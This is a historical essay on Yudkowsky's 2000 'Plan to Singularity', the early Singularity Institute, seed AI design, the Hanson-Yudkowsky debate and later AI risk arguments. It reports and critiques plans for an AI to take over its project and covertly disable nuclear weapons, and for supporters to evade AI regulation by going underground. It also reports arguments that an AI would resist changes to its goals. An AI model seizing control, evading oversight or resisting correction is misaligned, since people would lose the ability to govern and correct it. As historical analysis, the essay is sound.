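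Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve the problem by holding nanotechnology back. One of his rules was that trying to suppress a technology "only inflicts more damage". He saw a superhuman mind as the only remaining solution, and in the Plan he gave "singularity" a second meaning to match. As a goal, it meant the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe" and take the next step. That mind could be an AI or an upload, a human mind copied into a computer. He expected nanotechnology in 2010, AI in 2020 and, at the current rate, uploads in 2040. He also thought AI was much easier to speed up with money and programmers.

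He also gave a general rule for choosing between actions. For each action, multiply the probability of every possible future by its value, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. In his example, action A leads to nanowar with a probability of 30 per cent and to the singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. For action B the figures are 20 and 45 per cent. Let G be the value of the singularity and L the loss from nanowar, and count every other future as zero. Then

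value of A = 0.50G − 0.30L

value of B = 0.45G − 0.20L

B is better whenever L is more than half of G. So anyone who thinks nanowar would be at least as bad as the singularity would be good should accept a somewhat smaller chance of the singularity to make nanowar less likely. Yudkowsky said he never did the arithmetic and needed only rough proportions. He concluded that people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

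That follows only if every kind of singularity is much better than extinction. Building the AI first improves the odds of survival only if the AI is less likely to destroy humanity than nanotechnology would be if no AI came first. Yudkowsky argued at length that the risk from nanotechnology was high, but he wrote very little about the risk from the AI.

### Which premises failed

The nanotechnology forecast failed. It gave at most a 5 per cent chance that Drexler's machines would arrive outside the years 2002 to 2020, and nobody has built them. The forecast applied only if there was no singularity, and there was none by 2020, so it is fair to score it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel treats it as a fairly clear-cut failure, though he says he deliberately picked poor predictions and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time.

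Someone may still build such weapons, but the Plan depended on the danger coming soon. Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because he thought people might not have until 2020, but they turned out to have longer.

Nobody knows whether caution would have prevented the misuse of nanotechnology, or whether only a superhuman mind could have, because there has been no such technology to misuse. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, which is some evidence that people can live with terrible weapons, but Yudkowsky had already argued that nanotechnology would be different.

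He was right that AI could overtake nanotechnology. AI has advanced enormously since 2000, while Drexler's machines are still a proposal. However, the Plan did not cause AI's progress.

The institute's leaders now expect that a superhuman AI would not use its power well, though no one has yet tested this. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he thinks AI will kill everyone if developers keep making it smarter, because they have "very little ability to make these AIs care about good things". If he is right, a is large. And since n was about zero for the years up to 2020, even a small a would have made a superhuman AI in 2010 a net danger to human survival.

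### The plan step by step

Yudkowsky worked out the plan backwards from a seed AI, which he had described in "Coding a Transhuman AI" in 1998. On 28 April 1999, he believed he had found a path to it from a programming language he was designing. He published the plan on 1 January 2000, describing it in the announcement as a way to use open-source AI, whose code anyone may read, use and improve, "to spark the creation of an AI industry".

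The plan started from Yudkowsky's view that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He thought an isolated group would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and basic tools. He therefore wanted volunteers around the world to help build the core of the AI, which he called Aicore, as volunteers had built the Linux operating system. They would also develop his programming language, Flare, which he wanted to start with because it was easier to build and explain.

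The next step was to create an industry around Aicore. Yudkowsky wanted tools that would find bugs and make software cheaper to write, not machines that replaced human experts, which AI companies had often promised and failed to deliver. Information technology made up half of capital spending in the United States, he wrote, so even a modest saving would attract plenty of companies. Their money and improvements would make the core better, and because the tools worked on computer code, each improvement would also bring the AI closer to being able to rewrite itself.

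He worried that a company might patent something the project needed. A US patent lasted twenty years, and he expected nanowar before one could expire. He proposed a licence, which he called "patentleft", that would require anyone who built on Aicore to let open-source projects use any resulting patents.

A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the early development and eventually for the seed AI. Yudkowsky estimated that it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. At that scale, it would employ one programmer to work on Flare and Yudkowsky to work on Aicore. With $100 million to $1 billion, or more, he thought it should "definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He hoped to raise most of the money from Silicon Valley millionaires. He ruled out venture capital because investors would probably insist on keeping the code private,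 and because the aim was to end "the human condition", not to make a profit.

He called his development times "wild guesses". A first version of Flare might take six months to a year, and Aicore might do something impressive within two or three years. He did not expect many users for the first four years, and admitted this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years to do everything else by 2010, and he thought it pointless to plan those years in detail.

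Once the industry existed, a research team would turn the best version of Aicore into a seed AI called Elisson. If Elisson seemed able to reach superhuman intelligence, the institute would run it on the most powerful hardware it could get. This might mean quietly renting a supercomputer for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If the attempt failed, the team would continue its research and try again when a much better machine was available.

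Yudkowsky thought Elisson was unlikely to stop at the human level. If it did, the institute would have to announce it and "hope for the best". Otherwise, the AI would take over the project and develop nanotechnology, preferably in a small laboratory in the institute's basement. He guessed that developing it would take a couple of days. Tiny machines would then spread secretly across the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and "shut down riots".

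The last step would therefore have given one private group's AI sole control of the technology that Yudkowsky expected any other organisation to misuse. This was safer than letting another organisation control it only if the AI was better than the people who ran that organisation. The whole plan depended on this premise, which he had examined less than any other.

He also planned for losing the race, and this takes up more of the announcement's contents list than any other topic. If nanotechnology came first, his priority was to get some people into self-sufficient stations in space. The institute could also design in advance a seed AI that relied on the enormous speed of nanotechnological computers to make up for its lack of intelligence. In case of nuclear war, he suggested storing what people knew about AI somewhere likely to survive, perhaps Australia, for whoever rebuilt civilisation.

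### Opposing and evading regulation

Yudkowsky expected many people to hate the idea of the singularity, and he wanted supporters to prepare for governments to interfere. In the Plan, he wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI development, "or evade those regulations if they are successful".

He proposed that supporters keep copies of their work in several offshore locations, so that they could move the project to Australia or, "if necessary, China". He hoped legislators might hesitate to ban AI if a ban would only send the project abroad. If a complete ban came anyway, programmers could submit encrypted code anonymously instead of working through a public organisation. "In short, we may need to go underground," he wrote. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States, though, unless the singularity became a major public issue.

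Fear of regulation also affected the technical plan. In earlier drafts, Yudkowsky planned to run the final program on computers across the internet. He dropped this idea largely because it would need too much publicity and would be easy to ban with a new law. He thought the safest path required "no interference from politicians" and supercomputer companies that either believed in the project or chose to ignore it.

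All this makes sense if everyone will die unless the AI arrives in time, because a law that delays the AI could then kill everyone. It makes much less sense if nanotechnology is decades away. Yudkowsky saw that most people would have no say in what happened to them, and he recognised an ethical problem in leaving out "the average guy". But he considered the problem largely moot, because sooner or later someone would spread the idea of the singularity to everyone. Hearing about the project would still not give people any control over it.

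The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that by 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development. He had once planned to evade this kind of restriction.

### What changed when the institute began

Yudkowsky carried out one part of the Plan when the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, which soon led him to abandon much of the rest. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he declared large parts of the document obsolete on 1 September 2000. He explained in an added notice that the institute no longer planned to use open source and might not need an AI industry. The institute had compressed the whole timeline into "three stages of a seed AI designed by a private research team".

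Eight months earlier he had argued that no single project could build a mind. He now thought that it might take fewer resources, which he attributed to a better understanding of seed AI. He had set this out in the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", which came out in May. A notice on the Foresight Institute's website described the paper as a discussion of "how to build a general intelligence". He had not built a working system that showed a small team could build a mind, so the new plan depended heavily on whether his design was right. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

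The change also removed a safeguard. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had worried that the institute's board might lose its nerve or interfere with the AI's design. Because the code was open, the engineers could take it and start another institute if that happened. In a private project, they would need the institute's permission. Outsiders could also no longer inspect the code for mistakes.

The Singularity Institute was open about its intention to build an AI. In April 2001, Yudkowsky announced that it could now accept tax-deductible donations. The version of the announcement published by the Foresight Institute includes a statement of purpose, according to which the Singularity Institute was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the singularity, and beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". Its "long-term purpose is to directly implement" the singularity. *SingInst receives tax-exempt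 status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the shorter notice he posted to a mailing list, leaves this out and instead describes the world as having moved "just a little closer to the horizon".

The introduction to the Flare documentation, also from 2001 and quoted by Garfinkel in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, similarly describes the institute as "created with the mission of building a computer program far before its time", namely a true AI. Neither statement gives nanotechnology as the reason, so a reader who saw only these would not know why the institute was in such a hurry to build an AI.

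### Was the institute founded to make AI safe?

Later accounts disagree about the institute's original purpose. Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives it as "originally to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence" and dates the focus on risks to 2005. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* presents the change of September 2000 as a move towards "safe, self-improving AI", although Yudkowsky's notice about that change does not mention safety. The Timeline also gives the mission from 2000 onwards as creating a "Friendly" AI, but it takes the wording from tax filings, which an organisation normally completes after the year they cover.

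The Plan is better evidence of what Yudkowsky thought shortly before the founding. He wanted to speed up AI to keep humanity alive, so "founded to speed up AI" is accurate but leaves out the motive. The danger he had in mind came mostly from nanotechnology. He wanted the second version of Aicore to have a provisional set of goals, in case it unexpectedly started to improve itself without limit. The third version was to have a "safe" and fairly complete goal system, with almost all the precautions that a real AI would need. He had therefore thought about the AI's safety by January 2000, but he treated it as one feature among many.

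He was more worried that nervous people would spoil the design. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready to run when the board panics and demands "unworkable Asimov Laws", named after the rules that restrain robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He wanted whoever knew most about the AI to decide how to program it. He thought such a person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal" on purpose, "and that's enough for me". But this protects only against deliberate recklessness, because an engineer who understands the code very well can still be wrong about what the AI will do once it has rewritten itself.

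Fears about AI itself were already in the popular press. In April 2000, three months before the founding, Wired (2000) published an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who was troubled by a scenario in which people let intelligent machines make all their own decisions, leaving the human race "at the mercy of the machines". In the Plan, this was more or less the intended outcome, since the AI was to take over leadership of the project.

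Safety became much more prominent in 2001. That spring the institute circulated a draft called "Friendly AI", which it described in a notice published by the Foresight Institute as the "first specific proposal" for designing a benevolent AI. The institute published guidelines on the subject for AI researchers on 14 June, and the finished version of the draft, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, followed the next day.

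| Date | Document | Building a superhuman AI | Making that AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | "The Plan to Singularity" | The main aim, to outrun nanotechnology | Some precautions in later versions |
| September 2000 | Notice revising the Plan | Still the aim, now with a private team | Not mentioned |
| April 2001 | Statement of purpose | The "long-term purpose" | A subject of current research |
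| June 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* | Part of the setting | The main subject |

Wikipedia's date of 2005 is thus about four years too late for the start of serious work on safety, while the description "founded to make AI safe" places that work too early, at a time when Yudkowsky was mainly afraid of something else. The institute still had both aims in 2001, when it promoted Friendly AI and planned to build the singularity in the same announcement. Yudkowsky has since disowned both the plan and the first work on safety, and on his website he describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

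## 1998 to 2008: the assumption that AI would be written by hand

Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI began as a reply to Max More, who had doubted in Hanson's 1998 discussion that human-level AI would quickly lead to much greater intelligence. Yudkowsky tried to list the properties of a self-improving AI that affected whether this would happen, and realised that they needed a page of their own. He announced the page, *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), that September, when it was about half finished and 210 kilobytes long. He used "Power" to mean a superhuman mind, and one of the page's alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps".

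Yudkowsky kept revising the design and described a later version in a book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). The details changed, but in every version people would design the AI's mind part by part. Nobody built the AI. In June 1999 a list member asked whether he had started, and Yudkowsky answered that he first had to make sure there was an internet capable of running it and "a programming community capable of coding it".

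### What the programmers would write

The most obvious way to write an AI by hand is to type in what it should know. Companies did this in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. Yudkowsky thought this could never produce a mind, and explained why with an analogy. Suppose researchers did not know how addition works, so they stored every sum as a separate fact. For two numbers of 32 binary digits each, they would need

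2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19

entries, or eighteen billion billion. They might conclude that addition requires a vast amount of common sense, and recruit people over the internet to type it in. Yet a small circuit can add any two such numbers by combining their digits according to a few rules. Yudkowsky thought that researchers who stored facts about the world were making a similar mistake. They were recording the results of thinking without building whatever produces them. He admitted that the analogy was partly unfair, and it doesn't prove that common sense has a compact mechanism of this kind.

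Yudkowsky was just as critical of people who hoped to find one simple principle and run it on a big enough computer. In "The Plan to Singularity", he wrote that a seed AI was not "a matter of a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". By 2002 he called this hope "physics envy" and blamed it for most of AI's past failures.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. He granted that people could train them on any problem that was easy enough "relative to available computing power", but he called them generically intelligent, as opposed to generally intelligent. He used the term "tool-level AI" for programs that learn a single domain with a ready-made learning algorithm, and considered them "highly overrated" as a step towards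 anything better. As computers became more powerful, conversation and programming became easy enough by that standard.

His own proposal lay between these two approaches. He argued that human intelligence comes from many specialised parts working together, and that an AI would need a system roughly as complex, though less messy. He divided this system into five levels, each built on the one below.

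| Level | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Data structures | Programmers |
| Sensory modalities | Detecting edges in an image | Mostly programmers |
| Concepts | "Butterfly" | The AI's experience |
| Thoughts | A sentence that combines several concepts | The AI, from moment to moment |
| Deliberation | Planning or designing something | The AI, in sequences of thoughts |

People are born with a visual system that can form the category "butterfly" once they have seen a few. Similarly, the programmers would write the AI's vision and its ability to form categories, and the AI would learn about butterflies itself. If it needed a few ready-made concepts to get started, it should replace them with its own as soon as possible. Yudkowsky worried that an AI would be unable to modify knowledge in a form it could not have created. Such knowledge would also lack the related things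 that the AI would have learned along the way.

So "hand-coded" applies to the machinery of the mind, including the machinery for learning, but not to most of what the mind would know. Companies now build AI very differently. Their engineers write a learning procedure and choose the general shape of a network, and most of the machinery emerges in training along with the knowledge. For example, Yudkowsky considered the senses among the best candidates for direct programming, but in 2012 a trained network easily beat hand-designed programs at recognising objects in photographs, and it had learned its own edge detectors.

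He later gave up on the design, though he still thinks the 2002 theory a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

### Why Eurisko was the model

Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb, was the best evidence that a person could write something like a seed AI. Yudkowsky called it "the best existing example of a seed AI", or of any AI.

Eurisko's rules of thumb, or heuristics, were suggestions about where to look for good ideas. The program stored them in the same form as the things it was studying, so it could apply heuristics to other heuristics. For example, one heuristic might recommend investigating extreme cases, and another might change it to recommend cases close to the extremes. If the new version led to more discoveries, the program would use it more often.

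Eurisko produced useful results in game-playing and chip design. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a war game set in space, and won. Eurisko had much of what Yudkowsky wanted. One programmer had written it, it worked in several fields, and it improved some of its own methods.

But Eurisko had not taken off, and Lenat and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from this. Lenat decided that programs like Eurisko learned slowly because they knew too little, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought the field had abandoned a good tool. He was surprised that even Cyc apparently didn't reuse Eurisko's ideas, and suspected that other researchers had treated Eurisko as a failed theory of intelligence instead of a partial success they could build on.

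He acknowledged that Eurisko's results were controversial and that Lenat might have mildly exaggerated them. Lenat had guided the program closely and had not released its code, so other programmers could not easily tell how much of its success was due to him. This made Eurisko weak support for such an ambitious plan.

Yudkowsky had considered whether self-improvement would run out. Discussing a proposed worldwide pool in which AI programs would exchange improvements, he wondered whether the programs would find all the easy ones in the first two days, "after which nothing interesting will happen". He answered that an AI needed to understand its own design, which Eurisko did not.

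### One cycle of self-improvement

To give the AI that understanding, the programmers would start with a module for computer code. Yudkowsky called it a "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. People have no such sense for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. In *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he said he meant the analogy with the visual cortex to be exact. The codic cortex would notice simple features of a program, then more complex ones, as the visual cortex does with an image. Other parts of the AI would decide what to do about what it noticed.

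One cycle of improvement would go roughly like this.

1. The programmers write the first modules, including the codic cortex, and explain to the AI what each part is for.
2. The AI examines a small part of itself, such as the routine that retrieves concepts from memory. The programmers supply a simple measure of success, perhaps how quickly the routine finds a concept and how useful the concept turns out to be.
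3. The AI writes a new version of the routine, tests it, and keeps it if it scores better.
4. The improved AI starts again. It may now see improvements that it missed before, including improvements to the parts it uses to find improvements.

The last step is essential. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can also make code faster, but running the compiler repeatedly doesn't make it better at finding improvements.

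The institute wanted its programming language, Flare, to make the second and third steps easier. It launched the project on 24 July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. Flare would represent a program as a tree of labelled parts, so that people or the AI could attach notes to any part without disturbing the others. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes how this might work. A programmer marks a function as having no side effects, meaning it changes nothing outside itself, and attaches a test. The AI reads the notes, alters the function and runs it. If the new version has side effects, Flare reports an error. Otherwise the AI can measure whether the new version does better on the test.

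In a comment in KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky said that Flare would let the AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code". But according to the Flare documentation, at least nine-tenths of self-improving AI is cognitive science, which has very little to do with programming languages. So even a perfect Flare could have solved only a small part of the problem. The institute cancelled the project in 2003.

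Yudkowsky expected the AI to improve slowly until it understood its own architecture, and then very fast. In *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he argued that an AI's intelligence depends on how much computing power it has and how efficiently it uses that power, so a worse original design would lead to a bigger jump. For example, a badly designed first seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain just to be barely conscious. If it then learned to rewrite itself to be as efficient as a brain, it would need only 1 per cent of its hardware to maintain its old level of intelligence, and could use the other 99 per cent to become smarter.

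If the programmers wrote an efficient AI from the start, it would have less hardware to spare. It might then stay at about the human level for years, while computers doubled in power two or three times. Yudkowsky thought ten years was the upper limit. He also thought raw computing power might matter as much as all the details of the architecture, which was closer to what later happened than much of what he wrote in the following decade.

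The 2002 chapter is more cautious. Yudkowsky no longer thought anyone could count on exponential improvement in the early stages, when people would do nearly all the work. He warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because it would only start to help once the AI had some general intelligence. Without that, he thought, the AI would never be more than a compiler. Programmers would therefore first have to design a working general mind, which nobody had ever done.

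### How the goal system was to work

Yudkowsky decided early on that rules would not keep a seed AI safe. The table of contents of his 1998 paper includes the heading "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". That December, another list member, Billy Brown, wrote that no group of humans could impose lasting artificial constraints on such a complex system if it could modify itself. Yudkowsky replied, "Hallelujah, I finally found someone sane!" On this view, an AI has a reason to remove any rule that conflicts with its goals, and may be able to if it can rewrite its own program, so its safety has to come from the goals themselves.

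The programmers would give the AI a "supergoal", a description of what is valuable for its own sake. The AI would value everything else only as a way of achieving the supergoal, and would choose between actions much as the Plan had told people to. Suppose an AI values healthy patients and orders a drug because it expects the drug to cure them. If it learns that the drug doesn't work, it should immediately lose all interest in ordering more.

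Evolution gave people many separate drives that remain even when they no longer serve their original purpose. Yudkowsky pointed out that the sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, but people still want sex when they use contraception. He thought sensible programmers could avoid this in an AI.

The programmers would still have to choose the supergoal. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI should not need instructions for every situation. In his example, two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would find out which side is safer and direct the cars there, so its programmers would need to give it only the underlying concern about accidents.

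The programmers might also get the underlying concern wrong. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to take into account what they had intended, and to treat its current description of the supergoal as an approximation it could improve. He changed his mind about the right goal several times. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he joked that the text should not become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight", and he later added that the insight had taken two days.

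This sophisticated proposal anticipates the problem of an AI that follows its instructions too literally. But it assumes that the AI has a supergoal somewhere in its program that the programmers can find, read and change. That was a reasonable assumption for an AI they had written themselves.

### The 2008 debate about small teams

In the mid-2000s the institute still assumed, on its recruitment page for programmers, that a handful of brilliant people would be enough to build the AI. Robin Hanson questioned this assumption in late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

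Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

He then described Douglas Engelbart, the person he knew of who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help people make better tools. His team invented the mouse and built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 they demonstrated these along with video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had seen the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team broke up, and the tools did not seem to have made them radically more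 productive, even at making tools.

Hanson doubted that travelling through time to see a modern computer would have made much difference to Engelbart. Most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones to be effective, and these usually accumulate as a large community builds and uses the tools. If AI is like this, a small team with a few excellent ideas will not get far ahead of everyone else.

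Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's work was not recursive enough. Better tools helped Engelbart's team but did not make its members more intelligent. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2002. In one kind of process, such as human culture, a constant intelligence adds to a growing stock of knowledge. In the other, the improvements also make the improver smarter. Human culture had grown enormously without any great change in the human brain. If an AI could improve the equivalent of its brain, Engelbart's failure would be weak evidence of how far it could go.

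The two men also disagreed about the resources an AI would need. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post from near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that a well-designed mind would need less sensory data and fewer computing operations than a human. He thought a "small pool of programmer-teachers" would be enough at first, and that the AI could later learn from the huge amount of data available electronically.

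Hanson thought that accumulated knowledge mattered more than architecture. He admired Lenat's Cyc project, whose staff were gradually giving it a great deal of knowledge. In a post called "I Heart Cyc", he defended Lenat's view that people should enter knowledge by hand until an AI had enough to read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky had also taken one of Lenat's projects as a guide, but the one he admired was Eurisko, which had a clever design but little knowledge.

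### How the debate looks now

The idea that a small team could build AI has held up badly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 1,700 years to read that much text. Training also required a large supercomputer, and later models have needed far more computing power. The companies that build them employ thousands of people and depend on many more who make chips and software.

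Yudkowsky's claim was about a well-designed mind, and he could fairly object that nobody has built one. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. But he had expected a small team to find an efficient design before others succeeded by brute force, and no team did.

Hanson's favourite example, Cyc, also failed. Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023, but it never learned most of what it needed by reading. Language models did learn that way, without anybody first typing in common sense. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint about researchers who stored the results of thinking one by one.

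Cyc failed, but Hanson's broader argument holds up fairly well. He was right that a powerful AI would need a great deal of content from a large community, but wrong about how it would get it. Language models learn from the accumulated knowledge in text written by millions of people, most of whom had no idea that they were helping to build an AI.

The generality of these models supports Yudkowsky's view. A single model can translate, write programs and prove theorems without its developers having to build a separate tool for each task. That is much closer to the general mind he expected than to a large collection of specialised tools. Yet the developers achieved it with a fairly simple learning procedure and an enormous amount of hardware, the approach he had dismissed as physics envy. In the Plan, he had described how IBM kept adding computing power to its chess program Deep Blue until it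 beat the world champion, and he thought AI might benefit even more from added hardware. But he still expected the design to be the hard part.

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. Yudkowsky described something similar in 2002. In the third of his four stages of AI-driven improvement, the AI may have taken over a significant portion of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives almost all of the progress. Most people at the time would have found this far-fetched, and he deserves credit for taking it seriously.

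The details are more like Hanson's picture. Several large companies are using AI to help develop AI, they learn from one another, and none has left the rest of the world behind. Rather than rewriting its own mind overnight, the AI helps write programs and run experiments that people use to train the next model, and each round of training takes a lot of time and computing power. But AI's share of the work is still growing, so what has happened up to 2026 can't settle whether progress will eventually become as sudden as Yudkowsky predicted.

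In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that he "came off better than Robin Hanson" in their debate, judging by what had happened since. He thought that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had surprised people with Hanson's outlook. AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go, and AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without using any human games. This is a fair point against the view that an AI must start with a large store of human knowledge.

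In 2017, Hanson replied to an earlier version of this argument. He considered success at Go weak evidence about general intelligence, because Go is a narrow task and a general mind might need many different tools. His reply is weaker now because a single model can do so many things.

Others objected to how Yudkowsky scored predictions. One commenter said that his successes were not a meaningful forecasting record, since neither side had stated its predictions precisely enough to test. Another thought it unfair to accept vague forecasts as evidence that someone had been wrong but demand precise ones as evidence that they had been right. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, offered to bet with Yudkowsky on almost any measurable trend. Christiano could believe that a company might spend a billion dollars a year and then begin to earn about as much, but not that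 one would spend a hundred million dollars and then take over the world.

The commenter was right that nobody can calculate a score, because the debate contained several separate questions and each man can point to the ones where he did better. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky credited two other people with bold and correct predictions about how people would build a general AI. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had predicted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would work at all. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had predicted that it would keep working as the networks got bigger.

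### From written AI to grown AI

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the opposite premise, that companies grow modern AI rather than craft it. Engineers understand the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the AI performs well, but they did not choose the individual numbers and mostly can't tell what they do. They can't open the program and read its goals, as the institute's programmers would have done. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to behave well may end up with a goal that only happened to coincide with good behaviour during training.

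They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people use contraception. Yudkowsky used the same example in 2002 to illustrate a fault that careful programmers could avoid, but now he uses it to show what is likely to go wrong. He once thought he could make a superhuman AI safe because people would write it by hand. One of his main reasons for calling it dangerous today is that people don't write AI that way.

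Yudkowsky had an argument against trained goals well before companies were training powerful AI, which is some evidence that he didn't just keep his conclusion and look for a new premise. In a 2008 book chapter, he discussed a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness, partly from facial expressions, and to build their values on the result. Yudkowsky objected that a superhuman AI might fill the world with tiny pictures of smiling faces, because these could satisfy what it had learned even better than happy people do. At the time, however, this was an argument for designing the goals properly instead, which is no longer an option for anyone who builds AI in the usual way.

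Some early arguments didn't depend on how people would build the AI. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. For example, a system that pursues a goal has reason to improve itself, because a more capable system is more likely to succeed. This applies to a trained AI as much as to a hand-coded one, if training produces a system that pursues goals over long periods. Omohundro's argument assumes such a system, so it doesn't show how often training will produce one.

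The case against Asimov's laws also still holds. A short list of rules covers too few situations, however the AI is made. Developers of trained AI also can't simply insert a rule and be sure that the AI will obey it.

Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would protect its goals still holds, but only in part. He once explained it with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI might refuse to change its goals for the same reason. But while a seed AI could have read its own goals and copied them into the next version, a trained AI that wants its successor to share its goals would have to train it without knowing exactly what the training would produce. Its developers face much the same difficulty. This could make the AI more cautious about building a successor.

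The expectation of a sudden jump depended more heavily on hand-coding. The idea was that a seed AI would become much smarter once it understood its own architecture. A trained AI that read its own source code would find a fairly short program and billions of unexplained numbers, and it could understand the program without knowing how to improve the numbers. The original explanation for the jump therefore no longer works. A jump is still possible, because a trained AI could discover a much better way to train AI, and progress might then be very fast.

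The plan for Friendly AI depended on hand-coding most of all, since the institute intended to write the supergoal itself. Training has made one part of that plan easier. In 2001 Yudkowsky noted that people use a lot of complicated mental machinery to judge whether an action is friendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood this complexity, there might be "no need for design compromises". Language models have learned much of this complexity from human writing, and can often explain well why an action would be cruel or unfair. This is a reason for optimism that he did not have then.

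Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI can understand what people value without valuing it too. In the old design, the programmers would have made the AI value what it understood by writing a supergoal that referred to it. Developers now have to do this through training. Whether they can do so reliably depends on how trained systems behave, which cannot be learned from the designs of 1998 to 2008.

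## 2002 to 2013: how the institute stopped trying to build AI

In January 2001 Yudkowsky thought he had worked out how to build a superhuman AI on a cluster of ordinary computers. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising in late 2002 that he had to stop, admit he was not ready to write code, and say "I don't know how to do this yet."

The essay is one of a series about his early mistakes. Yudkowsky (2017) collected the series in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* and presented it as an illustration of irrational belief from his own history. The essays are the main source for how he changed his mind, but he wrote them from memory, at least five years after the events. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he told readers not to ask him to reread his old writings because it was too painful. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admitted that he wasn't sure what order things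 had happened in, "let alone what year", and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. The essays are good evidence of what he had come to regard as his mistakes, but weaker evidence of when he made them. But he left enough messages and papers from those years to check much of the story.

### The argument that a superintelligence would be good

In "The Plan to Singularity", Yudkowsky had largely taken it for granted that a superhuman AI would use its power well. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* gives his reason, an argument he had made in 1997. It begins by asking whether life has any meaning. If it does, people have failed to agree on what it is for 2,500 years, so they need a superintelligence to find out. If it doesn't, nothing is better or worse than anything else, and building a superintelligence can do no harm. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, and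 G the value gained by building a superintelligence if it does. Then

value of building = p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = pG

This is positive however small p is, as long as G is positive. Yudkowsky thought the argument also answered the fear that the AI would wipe out humanity. He reasoned that either wiping out humanity was right, or nothing was right, in which case the objection didn't matter either.

The arithmetic is correct, but G is positive only if a superintelligence that discovers what is right will also do it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had not even thought to state this assumption. People can know that something is cruel and do it anyway, and he had given no reason why a machine would be different. When a correspondent raised this doubt in those early years, he answered that he saw no way to settle it except by trying.

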